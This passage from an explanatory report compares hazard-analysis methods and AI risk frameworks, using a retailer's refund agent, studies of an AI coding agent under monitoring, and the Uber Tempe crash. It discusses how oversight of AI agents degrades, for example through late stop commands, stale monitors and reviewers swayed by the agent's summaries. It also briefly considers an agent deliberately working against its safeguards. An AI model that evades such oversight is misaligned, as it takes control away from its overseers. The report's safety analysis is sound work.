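
A carmaker that used only FMEA would have missed 11 hazards that STPA identified. With only STPA, it would have missed eight that FMEA identified, including a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had the highest risk score in the FMEA, and an attacker impersonating a measuring device.

The results only partly support the claim by STPA's developers that it is particularly good at revealing problems with software, human behaviour and interactions between components. Two of the 11 hazards that only STPA found concerned interactions between components, while none of those that only FMEA found did. Both analysts found many software hazards, and neither found any human error, possibly because the driver has little to do with this system. The STPA analyst described causes in more detail, especially missing and delayed signals. Sulaman and colleagues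 conclude that the two methods deliver similar results.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. The FMEA analyst found half of the 22 hazards on the STPA list (11). If the FMEA also covered half of all the hazards in the system, its 19 distinct hazards imply a total of about 38. The two analysts found 30 between them, so they would have missed about eight. They could have missed more, because both were likely to notice the same obvious hazards.

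Earlier studies favoured STPA more strongly. In one that Sulaman and colleagues describe, an STPA analysis of a new air traffic procedure produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analysis documents. But Sulaman and colleagues also point out that the people who made the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA had helped to develop STPA. People may well apply a method they helped to develop more thoroughly than an official team applies a routine one.

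There is moderate evidence that STPA reveals some hazards that FMEA misses. FMEA also reveals some that STPA misses, so the case for using both is stronger than the case for replacing FMEA with STPA.

### What the AI studies found

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They spoke to developers of the first two. For the third, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

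The nine control diagrams, three for each system, included the teams that collect data and build models as well as the users. A common problem was missing feedback between teams. For example, developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier, and the two groups have no regular way to report problems to each other. In another scenario, the analyst who should write safety requirements for an image generator doesn't have time to review the data before the launch.

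Rismani and colleagues used this experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people without training in system safety. Four graduate students tested a draft, and their comments helped make the language clearer. With so few testers and no comparison group, the study can't show whether people find more hazards with PHASE than with an FMEA worksheet.

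Barrett and colleagues took a more general approach in their STAMP study of December 2025. They classified the ways in which people could lose control of an AI system by where each one arises in a feedback loop. In their loop, people are the controller, and the controlled process is a system that contains AI. Several of the causes concern organisations and timing:

- Regulators set rules too late, or the rules are too vague to apply.
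- An organisation depends on the system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off.
- Managers relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong yet.
- The AI system acts faster than people can respond.

The retailer could use this as a list of prompts. The third cause, for instance, might lead it to ask who could cancel the weekly reviewer test after a few good months. Barrett and colleagues tried their classification on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency whose AI agents search chats for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to use. They did not compare it with other methods or claim that it is complete or the best available.

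In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues produced the most detailed of the AI studies. They applied STECA, STPA and FRAM to an AI coding agent that a generic AI developer uses internally. They assumed the company already monitored the agent, restricted its access and had people review its code, and asked what could still go wrong.

For STECA, they compiled a concept document from developers' published safety frameworks, other public documents and legislation. Their analysis of it produced about 50 items that were incomplete or inconsistent. Four tasks had no named person or team to carry them out:

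- maintaining the policy on who and what has access
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting deployment
- reporting incidents

The published material also identified someone who could expand the agent's deployment, but no one who could reduce it. Software enforced several policies, but the material didn't identify who kept them up to date.

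The main STPA example was a stop command that reaches the agent after the harm has happened. The safety team might notice the problem but have to wait for approval, or the warning might be stuck in a queue. As in the retailer's $2,000 loss, the alarm and the off switch both work, but the response as a whole is too slow. The public documents contain no information on how fast harm builds up, so they give no basis for a time limit.

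With FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues identified four ways in which safeguards could weaken gradually during normal work. The refund line could develop similar problems.

| Pattern | At the AI developer | A similar case at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards loosen together | Exceptions accumulate and reviewers get more code to check, while the review rules stay the same | Managers shorten reviews and relax the screening model in the same month to clear a backlog |
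| A new model replaces the old one | Monitoring is still set up for the old model | The retailer still tests its reviewer with the old agent's mistakes |
| The agent's work becomes the standard | Code and tests that the agent wrote become the reference for judging new code | New reviewers learn from refunds that the agent proposed |
| The agent's explanation influences the review | The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code | The reviewer reads the agent's summary before looking at the receipt |

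A sceptic could object that modelling interactions mostly renames known risks. An ordinary table of tasks and owners would reveal the four tasks without an owner. Applying the HAZOP guide word "late" would identify the delayed stop command. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires a new risk assessment after a significant change, and a new model should count as one. Safeguards that loosen together under the same pressure are a slowly developing common-cause failure.

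Carlucci and colleagues reply that tests of the model alone would not have revealed their findings. This is true, but testing the model alone is a weak baseline. They set aside fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA for theoretical reasons, without trying them on the coding agent, so it is unknown how much a competent team would have found with these older methods.

A better reply is that an interaction model can connect known risks. The STECA analysis showed that nobody was publicly responsible for keeping access policies up to date, and the FRAM analysis showed how exceptions to such policies could accumulate. Together, these findings explain why a company might not notice the problem for months. Carlucci and colleagues also dropped one pattern because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management, so they made some effort to avoid renaming existing problems.

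The retailer could test the objection on its own system by checking whether each new entry leads to a requirement that isn't already in its risk register. The once-only payment rule would pass if the register contained only the reviewer's mistakes, but not if an FMEA team had already written the rule down. For AI systems in general, interaction models plausibly reveal hazards that simpler system-level methods miss, but these studies don't test whether they do.

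### Changing a design or decision

The comparisons outside AI provide little evidence on whether anybody acts on the results. The students in Stuttgart wrote requirements, but nobody built anything from them, and Sulaman and colleagues left the choice of countermeasures out of their FMEA.

Google provides more relevant evidence because its engineers use STPA on systems in operation. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone, 2024), published by the computing association USENIX, describes how the site reliability engineers who keep the company's services running adopted Leveson's approach. They wanted to move beyond preventing failures of single components and understand how complex systems interact.

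In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Google reports "increasing success" in finding problems early enough to prevent outages. According to a biography accompanying Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, one engineer spent five years applying STPA and a related method to dozens of critical internal systems. A company would probably not continue that long if the analyses never led to a useful change.

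Google is describing its own programme, however, and reports "increasing success" rather than a number of changes. Its engineers might have found some of the same problems in an ordinary design review. STPA has probably led to changes in real software, but the evidence doesn't show how many of them depended on the method.

The AI studies provide less evidence on this point. Rismani and colleagues suggest, for example, that missing feedback about training data could mean somebody needs to approve the data's quality. This is sensible, but their paper covers the analysis, not what the three projects did with it.

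Carlucci and colleagues also had only public documents to work from, and a developer could have somebody in charge of access policy without mentioning it. They acknowledge this and argue that the omission is still a finding, particularly for the risk assessments and summaries that the law requires. This is a good answer for a regulator or customer, who can't rely on a safeguard without knowing who runs it. What the finding means for the developer is less certain. The analysis has revealed something important if nobody has the job, but if somebody already does, publishing their name won't make the system any safer.

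They also recommend that regulators consider asking developers to report operating figures regularly, such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the amount of agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity. The public would see summaries, and an auditor would get the sensitive details in confidence. These figures would be more useful than a statement that human review exists. The recommendation is still a proposal, so it doesn't yet count as a case where an interaction model changed a decision.

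### Agreement between analysts

Carlucci and colleagues did not measure how much results would vary between analysts. That would require at least two people to apply the same method to the same system independently, which none of these studies did. In Stuttgart, only one group used each method on each system. In the PHASE study, one author carried out the analyses and the others reviewed them, which can catch mistakes but doesn't show what a second person would have produced alone.

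Differences between analysts also make it harder to compare methods. In the collision-avoidance study, two analysts used different methods, and 11 of the 30 hazards they identified (37%) appeared in both analyses. If two analysts who both used FMEA would normally share 80%, then most of the difference in the study probably came from the choice of method. But if they would also share only 37%, changing the analyst would matter as much as changing the method, and a carmaker might gain just as much from a second FMEA by a different analyst.

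The retailer could test this over a few days by having four people analyse the refund line separately, two with FMEA and two with STPA. If people using the same method agreed much more closely than people using different methods, that would be evidence that the method makes a difference, though four people are too few for a firm conclusion. The retailer would get a longer list of hazards either way.

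Language models add another source of variation. Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to generate possible loss scenarios and another to group them into types. They also used a language model to suggest patterns for the FRAM analysis. They warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage. Repeating the work with a different language model could produce a different list even if the human judgements were the same.

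If the retailer only wants to find hazards, two different lists are an advantage because it can combine them. Disagreement between analysts is a bigger problem when somebody wants to compare results, for example between two companies or between this year and last. ISO/IEC 42001 requires repeated risk assessments to give comparable results, so a retailer that used STPA for this purpose should update last year's control structure rather than ask a new analyst to start again. It is unknown whether analysts agree closely enough for such comparisons.

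### Cost and priorities

The Stuttgart experiment has the best data on how long each method takes. The STPA groups took 23% longer than the FMEA groups and listed roughly 36% more requirements, so they produced about 10% more per hour. This advantage is small, and the calculation counts every requirement equally. The STPA groups used 116 of their 120 minutes on average, so the limit may have stopped some of them before they finished. The two analysts in the collision-avoidance study spent about the same time on each method, but they estimated this afterwards instead of keeping exact records.

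Two hours of work on a train door is little guide to the effort needed to analyse a large AI system. Rismani and colleagues list the necessary expertise and time among the limitations of PHASE. Google says it needs more people trained in STPA to use the method more widely, and it has developed its own course to train them. Large companies can use trained staff on many systems, but a small retailer may have only one system to analyse.

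A rough calculation can still help the retailer decide. Suppose two employees spend three days each on STPA at $60 an hour, which costs $2,880, and the code to prevent double payments costs another $500. If the retailer was making 0.5 double payments a day at $50 each, the fix saves $25 a day and recovers the full $3,380 in about 135 days. But if an FMEA had already revealed the double payments, the retailer would have made that saving anyway, and only the analysts' other findings could justify the $2,880.

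The list creates more work because an interaction model doesn't rank its results. Investigating 50 items like those in the STECA analysis for two hours each would take the retailer 100 hours, about twice as long as the analysis took. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because they had no data on how often the problems occur or how much harm they cause. They argue that figures based on public documents would look more precise than they are, and they leave the ranking to developers who have records of incidents and reviews.

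This is reasonable for outside researchers, and a quick score isn't necessarily better than none. The FMEA of the collision-avoidance system gave an attack that impersonates a measuring device only 15 points out of 125, because such an attack seemed very unlikely. Sulaman and colleagues use this case to show that scores can mislead, since the attack could make the whole system unsafe. Inside a company, though, somebody has to decide what to fix first. The retailer could start with hazards it can count in its own records, such as double payments, and with those that would be very expensive even if they happened only once.

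A few days of analysis could easily be worth it for a system like the refund line, where a single design flaw can cost thousands of dollars a year. None of these studies compared the full cost, including training and follow-up, with the losses avoided, so it is too early to say that interaction models generally pay for themselves.

### Foreseeing incidents

The hardest test is whether analysts can identify incidents before they happen. They would have to list hazards, wait, and compare the list with what went wrong. None of the AI studies did this. Carlucci and colleagues state that they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice, and that confirming this would require operational data from developers.

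Google's experience shows how easily an explanation of a past incident can be mistaken for a prediction. BestHub's retelling of Google's article describes a 2021 incident in which a program that adjusts quotas for computing resources received incorrect figures on a service's usage and set its quota far too low. The reduction didn't take effect immediately, so the system remained in this hazardous state for weeks without any loss. When the reduction took effect, it caused a major outage.

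The incident fits STPA very well. A controller received wrong feedback, so its model of the process was wrong and it gave an unsafe command. The incident also shows why distinguishing hazards from losses is useful, since a team that had checked for unsafe quotas would have had weeks to correct the problem. But people who already know how an incident happened can describe it in the terms of almost any method. Google uses a separate method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), for past incidents and reserves STPA for looking ahead.

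Google's claim that it finds problems before they cause outages is difficult to check, because once engineers fix a hazard, nobody can tell whether it would have led to an outage. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving analysts the design documents from before a known incident without telling them what happened. Some analysts would use STPA and others FMEA. If the STPA group identified the cause more often, that would be good evidence for STPA.

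The researchers would also need to define a correct prediction in advance. "Feedback is delayed" would match a great many incidents, while "the payment service confirms after the agent has stopped waiting" would match very few. They should also count the predictions that didn't come true, because an analyst who lists 500 scenarios will probably include the next incident, but the company may not be able to pick it out from the other 499.

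FRAM also isn't designed to foresee an AI agent deliberately working against its safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues respond that none of their four patterns depends on such behaviour. An overworked reviewer is a problem even if the agent is entirely cooperative, so the patterns remain useful. But the absence of deliberate misbehaviour from a FRAM analysis isn't evidence that it won't happen, so a developer who is worried about it also needs security analysis and adversarial testing.

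## How the four approaches fit together on one system

A company can use all four approaches together, because each produces something different. It needs to know when work done for one also counts towards another. The easiest way to find out seems to be a *crosswalk*, a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another.

### NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001

NIST lists the related parts of ISO/IEC 42001 for each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. Four of these entries are particularly relevant to the refund line.

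| AI RMF | What should be true | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Map 5.1 | The organisation has documented the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact | Clause 6.1.2 on risk assessment; guidance on impact assessment |
| Measure 2.6 | The system is safe, stays within the risk tolerance and can fail safely | Clause 8.2 on risk assessment; guidance on testing, monitoring and event logs |
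| Manage 1.4 | The organisation has documented the remaining risk to buyers and end users | Guidance on impact assessments, technical documentation and information for users |
| Manage 2.4 | Somebody can switch off a system that isn't working as intended | Guidance on intended use, design processes, technical documentation and information for users |

Some of these matches are loose. To satisfy Manage 2.4, the retailer needs a working off switch and a person responsible for it. Going by their titles, the matching entries concern intended use, design and documentation, so the retailer could write a good user manual for its refund agent and still have no way to stop the payments.

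Matched provisions can also differ in how binding they are. For 34 of the 72 subcategories, including Manage 1.4 and 2.4, NIST lists only guidance from Annex B, which covers control measures that a company can omit if it justifies doing so. Even a match with a binding clause may not have the same effect. Under Measure 2.6, the retailer has to demonstrate that the refund line is safe, whereas clause 8.2 only requires a risk assessment, which the retailer could carry out properly and still conclude that the refund line isn't safe enough.

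NIST based its crosswalk on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the text published in December 2023, so users should check the clause numbers. The crosswalk also contains a few errors, such as labeling guidance entry B.2.2 "AI policy" in three rows and "Customers" in a fourth. It still helps users find documents that might serve both frameworks, as long as somebody reads both provisions before ticking off a row.

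### A joint taxonomy and its limits

Dhiman's August 2026 paper argues that crosswalks make the frameworks look more interchangeable than they are, and proposes a joint taxonomy for the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. A company would keep one list of control measures, sorted into eight domains such as human oversight, data quality and monitoring. It would link each measure to the provisions the measure serves and to the evidence that the measure works. A bank with a credit-scoring system could then give the same bias evaluation to its own risk team, a certification auditor and an EU authority.

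Dhiman identifies several differences that the taxonomy can't remove:

- **Legal status:** an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't establish that a system complies with the AI Act.
- **Subject:** the standard covers the organisation, while the Act covers individual systems and the companies that provide or use them. One company-wide measure may therefore need a separate record for each system.
- **Risk:** credit scoring is high-risk under the Act because it is on a list, even if the bank measures little harm from its own system. Dhiman would have the bank record both results and not let the measurement override the law.
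- **Enforcement:** fines under the Act can reach 7% of a company's global turnover, whereas nobody directly enforces the AI RMF.

Dhiman has not tested the taxonomy in a company, and proposes to measure later how much duplicate work it saves. It seems likely to save some, since the three texts often call for similar records. But the taxonomy, like the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, gives no procedure for finding hazards.

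### One finding, from discovery to sign-off

The double refund, in which the agent requests a payment again because the confirmation is late or lost, shows how the approaches can work in sequence. The STPA team finds the hazard and writes a requirement that the payment service pay each refund number only once. At this point the team doesn't know how often double refunds happen.

The AI RMF's Map and Measure functions prompt the retailer to find out. Under Map 5.1, the retailer records its estimate of 0.5 double payments a day at $50 each, and notes that customers may have to return money they have already spent. To check the estimate, it searches 90 days of payments for refunds it paid twice. If the estimate is right, it should find about 45.

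A programmer then adds the once-only rule, and the retailer tests it in a copy of the system by withholding 1,000 confirmations, so that the agent requests 1,000 payments again. If the rule blocks them all, the retailer can be 95% confident that it fails for at most 0.3% of repeats. With one repeat every two days in normal use, that means at most 0.0015 double refunds a day, or one every 22 months. This assumes that the repeats in the test resemble real ones. The test is much quicker than waiting another 90 days, and 45,000 payments without a double refund in that time would only support a limit of about one in 15,000, or one a month.

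So far, the retailer has a good test that somebody might run once and forget. Under its ISO/IEC 42001 management system, the retailer assigns the risk to the payments manager and records it in the risk register. The retailer treats each new version of the payment service as a significant change, so the manager has to repeat the test and keep the results for an auditor. Under clause 10.2, the manager also looks for the same problem elsewhere and finds that phone refunds don't yet use the same refund numbers.

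Even if double payments average one every 22 months, a single day could be much worse. Suppose a software update removes the once-only rule, and double refunds start costing the retailer $50 a minute. If it can tolerate a loss of $1,000, it has 20 minutes to detect the fault and respond, as the control theory calculation showed. It therefore adds a program that compares payments with refund numbers every ten minutes and can stop all payments within another minute, which limits the loss to $50 × 11 = $550. In case that program fails too, the retailer sets a daily spending limit of $30,000. Genuine refunds come to $25,000 on an average day, so at most $5,000 could go on duplicates.

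The safety case combines these results and shows that the total could exceed the retailer's limit of 0.1 wrong payments a day. After the improvements to human review, wrong proposals cause 0.1 a day, and double payments cause at most 0.0015. Each row in the risk register is within the limit, but the total could be 0.1015. The retailer could fix this by reducing the reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 9%, which would bring the total down to at most 0.0915. The safety case should also state any unresolved doubts, for example that employees may forget to enter the refund number when they pay by phone. A manager can then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

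| Approach | Question it answers | Output | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | How could the system cause a loss? | Hazards, their possible causes and safety requirements | Often, how likely each hazard is |
| AI RMF | Who could be harmed, how badly, and how should the organisation respond? | A profile with impacts, measurements and responses | How to search for hazards, and how much risk to tolerate |
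| ISO/IEC 42001 | Who is responsible, and are they doing the work? | A risk register, a treatment plan and audit records | Whether the organisation's own limit is strict enough |
| Control theory | How fast must a response be, and how large can the loss get? | Time limits, spending limits and sometimes a proof | Anything missing from the equations |
| Safety case | Does the evidence justify using the system? | An argument with its evidence and doubts | Who has the right to accept the remaining risk |

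The program that compares payments is a new part of the system and could block legitimate refunds by mistake, so the team has to add it to the control structure and look for new hazards. A small retailer could document all of this in a few pages and skip the certificate, but it would still need a named owner and a rule for repeating the test.

### Where the approaches conflict

The daily spending limit protects the retailer at its customers' expense. If customers are owed $36,000 on a busy day after a sale, the limit holds back $6,000 of it. The risk register would list the limit as a control against wrongful payments, while the impact assessment under clause 6.1.4 should list it as a possible harm to customers. The mathematical condition holds as long as spending stays below $30,000. None of the approaches can be used to decide whose loss matters more. The retailer could reduce the conflict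 by having an employee check the held refunds and release the genuine ones the same evening.

Another conflict is between judging a process and judging a product. An auditor could look at the retailer's files and find that it tests its controls, records the results and corrects problems. A safety engineer could look at the same files and reject the safety case because the total of 0.1015 is over the limit. Both would be right, but the disagreement affects how the retailer spends its time, because it can't use a week spent preparing for the audit to reduce the reviewer's miss rate.

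Certificates also last longer than models. If a vendor updates the screening model every month, the retailer will use 36 versions during a three-year certificate, and each version needs new test results even though the certificate stays valid. The retailer can limit retesting by separating evidence that depends on the model from evidence that doesn't. The once-only rule and the spending limit work the same way whichever model screens the proposals, so only the model's miss rate, and perhaps the reviewer's, needs measuring again.

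The hardest conflict is over who may accept the remaining risk. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves this to designated managers, and the AI RMF doesn't give buyers or end users a say. Under British safety law, managers can't waive the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. These rules lead to similar decisions when a manager accepts a loss of the retailer's own money, but they can differ when the risk falls on someone else, such as a customer with an honest claim. A retailer could at least require approval for such risks from somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on refunds.

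### The safety frameworks of AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written their own rules, called frontier safety frameworks, for managing severe risks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. It concentrates on standards for risk management and product safety, such as ISO 31000 and Guide 51, rather than ISO/IEC 42001. Developers have since revised some of the frameworks.

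They differ most in how they set limits. Developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. A similar rule for the retailer might be "if the agent can pay refunds without approval, limit each refund to $20". This rule is easy to apply, but nobody can tell from it how many wrong payments to expect. Risk standards instead define limits by likelihood and severity, as aviation does for catastrophic failures. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers rarely justify their thresholds or explain how test results translate into likelihood and severity. It is also unclear whether the thresholds for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, represent the same level of risk.

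Developers also tend to start with a fixed list of dangers, while the standards describe a process for finding them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, OpenAI considers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring that a risk be measurable is practical, because a company can't tell when a model has crossed a threshold it can't measure. Measure 1.1 of the AI RMF instead has the team record the risks it cannot measure. A danger that nobody yet knows how to test for would go on that record but fall outside OpenAI's criteria.

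The developers are ahead of the standards in other respects. Meta links its risk levels directly to three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release. Anthropic and Microsoft use a quick initial assessment to decide when a model needs a more thorough one. Some frameworks include channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly address. Some also include stress tests by outsiders, which risk standards rarely include.

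The frameworks differ on who makes safety decisions. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive determine whether some safeguards are sufficient and share their plans with the board. The standards place ultimate responsibility with top management and have a separate body oversee it. The standards also require enough staff and money for the work, while most of the frameworks are vague about these resources or don't mention them. Before deployment, Microsoft considers whether a model's benefits outweigh the residual risk.

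Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards' structure with the frameworks' specific safeguards. This is reasonable, though their evidence comes from published documents, and developers may do more than they disclose. They also point out that researchers have hardly explored whether established techniques such as HAZOP and fault trees work for frontier AI.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. This makes it easier for outsiders to see which standards a developer uses. But developers only have to describe how they incorporate standards, so they still have a lot of freedom to choose which ones to use and how closely to follow them.

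### The Tempe crash, second by second

A real accident is a harder test of how the approaches divide the work. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo. An employee in the driver's seat, the *operator*, was supposed to take over in an emergency.

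The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Did not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
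| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Expected her to stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Made the same two predictions |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

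The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after it.

This happened partly because the system was designed to discard the woman's earlier positions each time its classification of her changed, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It was also designed to predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did here.

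ATG had introduced the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not just make it less severe.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but ATG's design switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

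ATG relied on the operator to make up for these limitations. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It also blamed ATG's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. The pedestrian had crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient, which the NTSB also listed as contributing factors.

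The findings also covered ATG's organisation. ATG had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

### What the approaches could have added beforehand

A fault tree would have shown how little protection was left. With two employees in the car, a crash would normally have required the software to miss a pedestrian and both employees to fail to notice. With one employee and no automatic braking from the Volvo system, it required only that the software fail while one person was looking away. Multiplying the probabilities of these two events would have underestimated the risk, because they aren't independent. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor an automated system less carefully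 the more reliable it is. Improving the software could therefore make the operator a less effective backup.

An STPA team would have looked for missing feedback between the two controllers, the software and the operator. During the pause, the software left the braking to the operator without alerting her. The team could have required the alarm to sound as soon as the system recognises an emergency. In this crash, that would have given the operator 1.2 seconds of warning instead of 0.2. She might then have braked or steered before the impact, though even that may have been too late.

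A control engineer could have calculated how far ahead the system had to recognise a danger. ATG limited automated braking to 7 m/s², and the braking could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second:

1. The car travels at 44 mph, or 19.7 metres a second.
2. It takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and covers about 25 metres in that time.
3. It is then travelling at 14.8 metres a second and needs another 14.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres to stop.

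The total is 41 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. If the system recognised an obstacle with less time than that left, it couldn't stop in time within its own limits. A one-second pause used up almost 20 more metres. The pause was useful if the alarm was false or the operator was already reacting, but if the danger was real and the operator was distracted, it made a crash worse or more likely. Engineers could have done this calculation before the car drove on a public road.

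The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 didn't exist in 2018, but we can still apply them to the case. Measure 2.6 covers whether a system can fail safely and how quickly it responds to failures. Under Govern 3.2, ATG would have had to define the operator's role in overseeing the software. ISO/IEC 42001 would have been most useful when ATG removed the second operator, plainly a significant change that would have required a new risk assessment. If an auditor had asked how often supervisors checked the recordings, ATG couldn't have answered, because it kept records only of the checks that found a violation.

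A safety case would have required ATG to claim that operators watch the road and to support that claim with evidence. ATG had hours of video that could have tested the claim. An obvious defeater would have been that operators use their phones when nobody checks, and a modest sample of recordings might have confirmed it.

None of this guarantees that ATG would have made a different decision. It switched to one operator to run more test cars, and it had reason to think one person could manage, because a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events. Under both frameworks, managers could have assessed the extra risk, documented it and accepted it on behalf of pedestrians who didn't know about the test.

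### Allowing for hindsight

Knowing how the crash happened makes some of these questions look more obvious than they were. The loss of position data is the best example. A team could have found this flaw by asking what happens when an object's classification changes, but a driving system has thousands of such details, and a competent team could easily have missed this one.

ATG's record provided very little evidence about fatal crashes, though it might also have looked reassuring. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents across its test sites, another vehicle had hit the test car. Its cars had also driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, covering about 560,000 miles. Even if nobody had died on any of those trips, the rule for failure-free testing would support a limit of only one death per 187,000 miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year and only just meets that limit would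 kill somebody about every 16 years. Any trips from before the change also had a second employee in the car, so they are even weaker evidence about testing with one employee.

ATG had other warnings. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they often saw them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though it seldom checked. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers. A hazard analysis in the autumn of 2017 would therefore very probably have identified the hazards of a distracted operator and a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, even if it had missed the flaw in the tracking software.

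ATG also turned out to have workable alternatives. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car and installed cameras that sounded an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system had priority, so the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at 25 mph or less.
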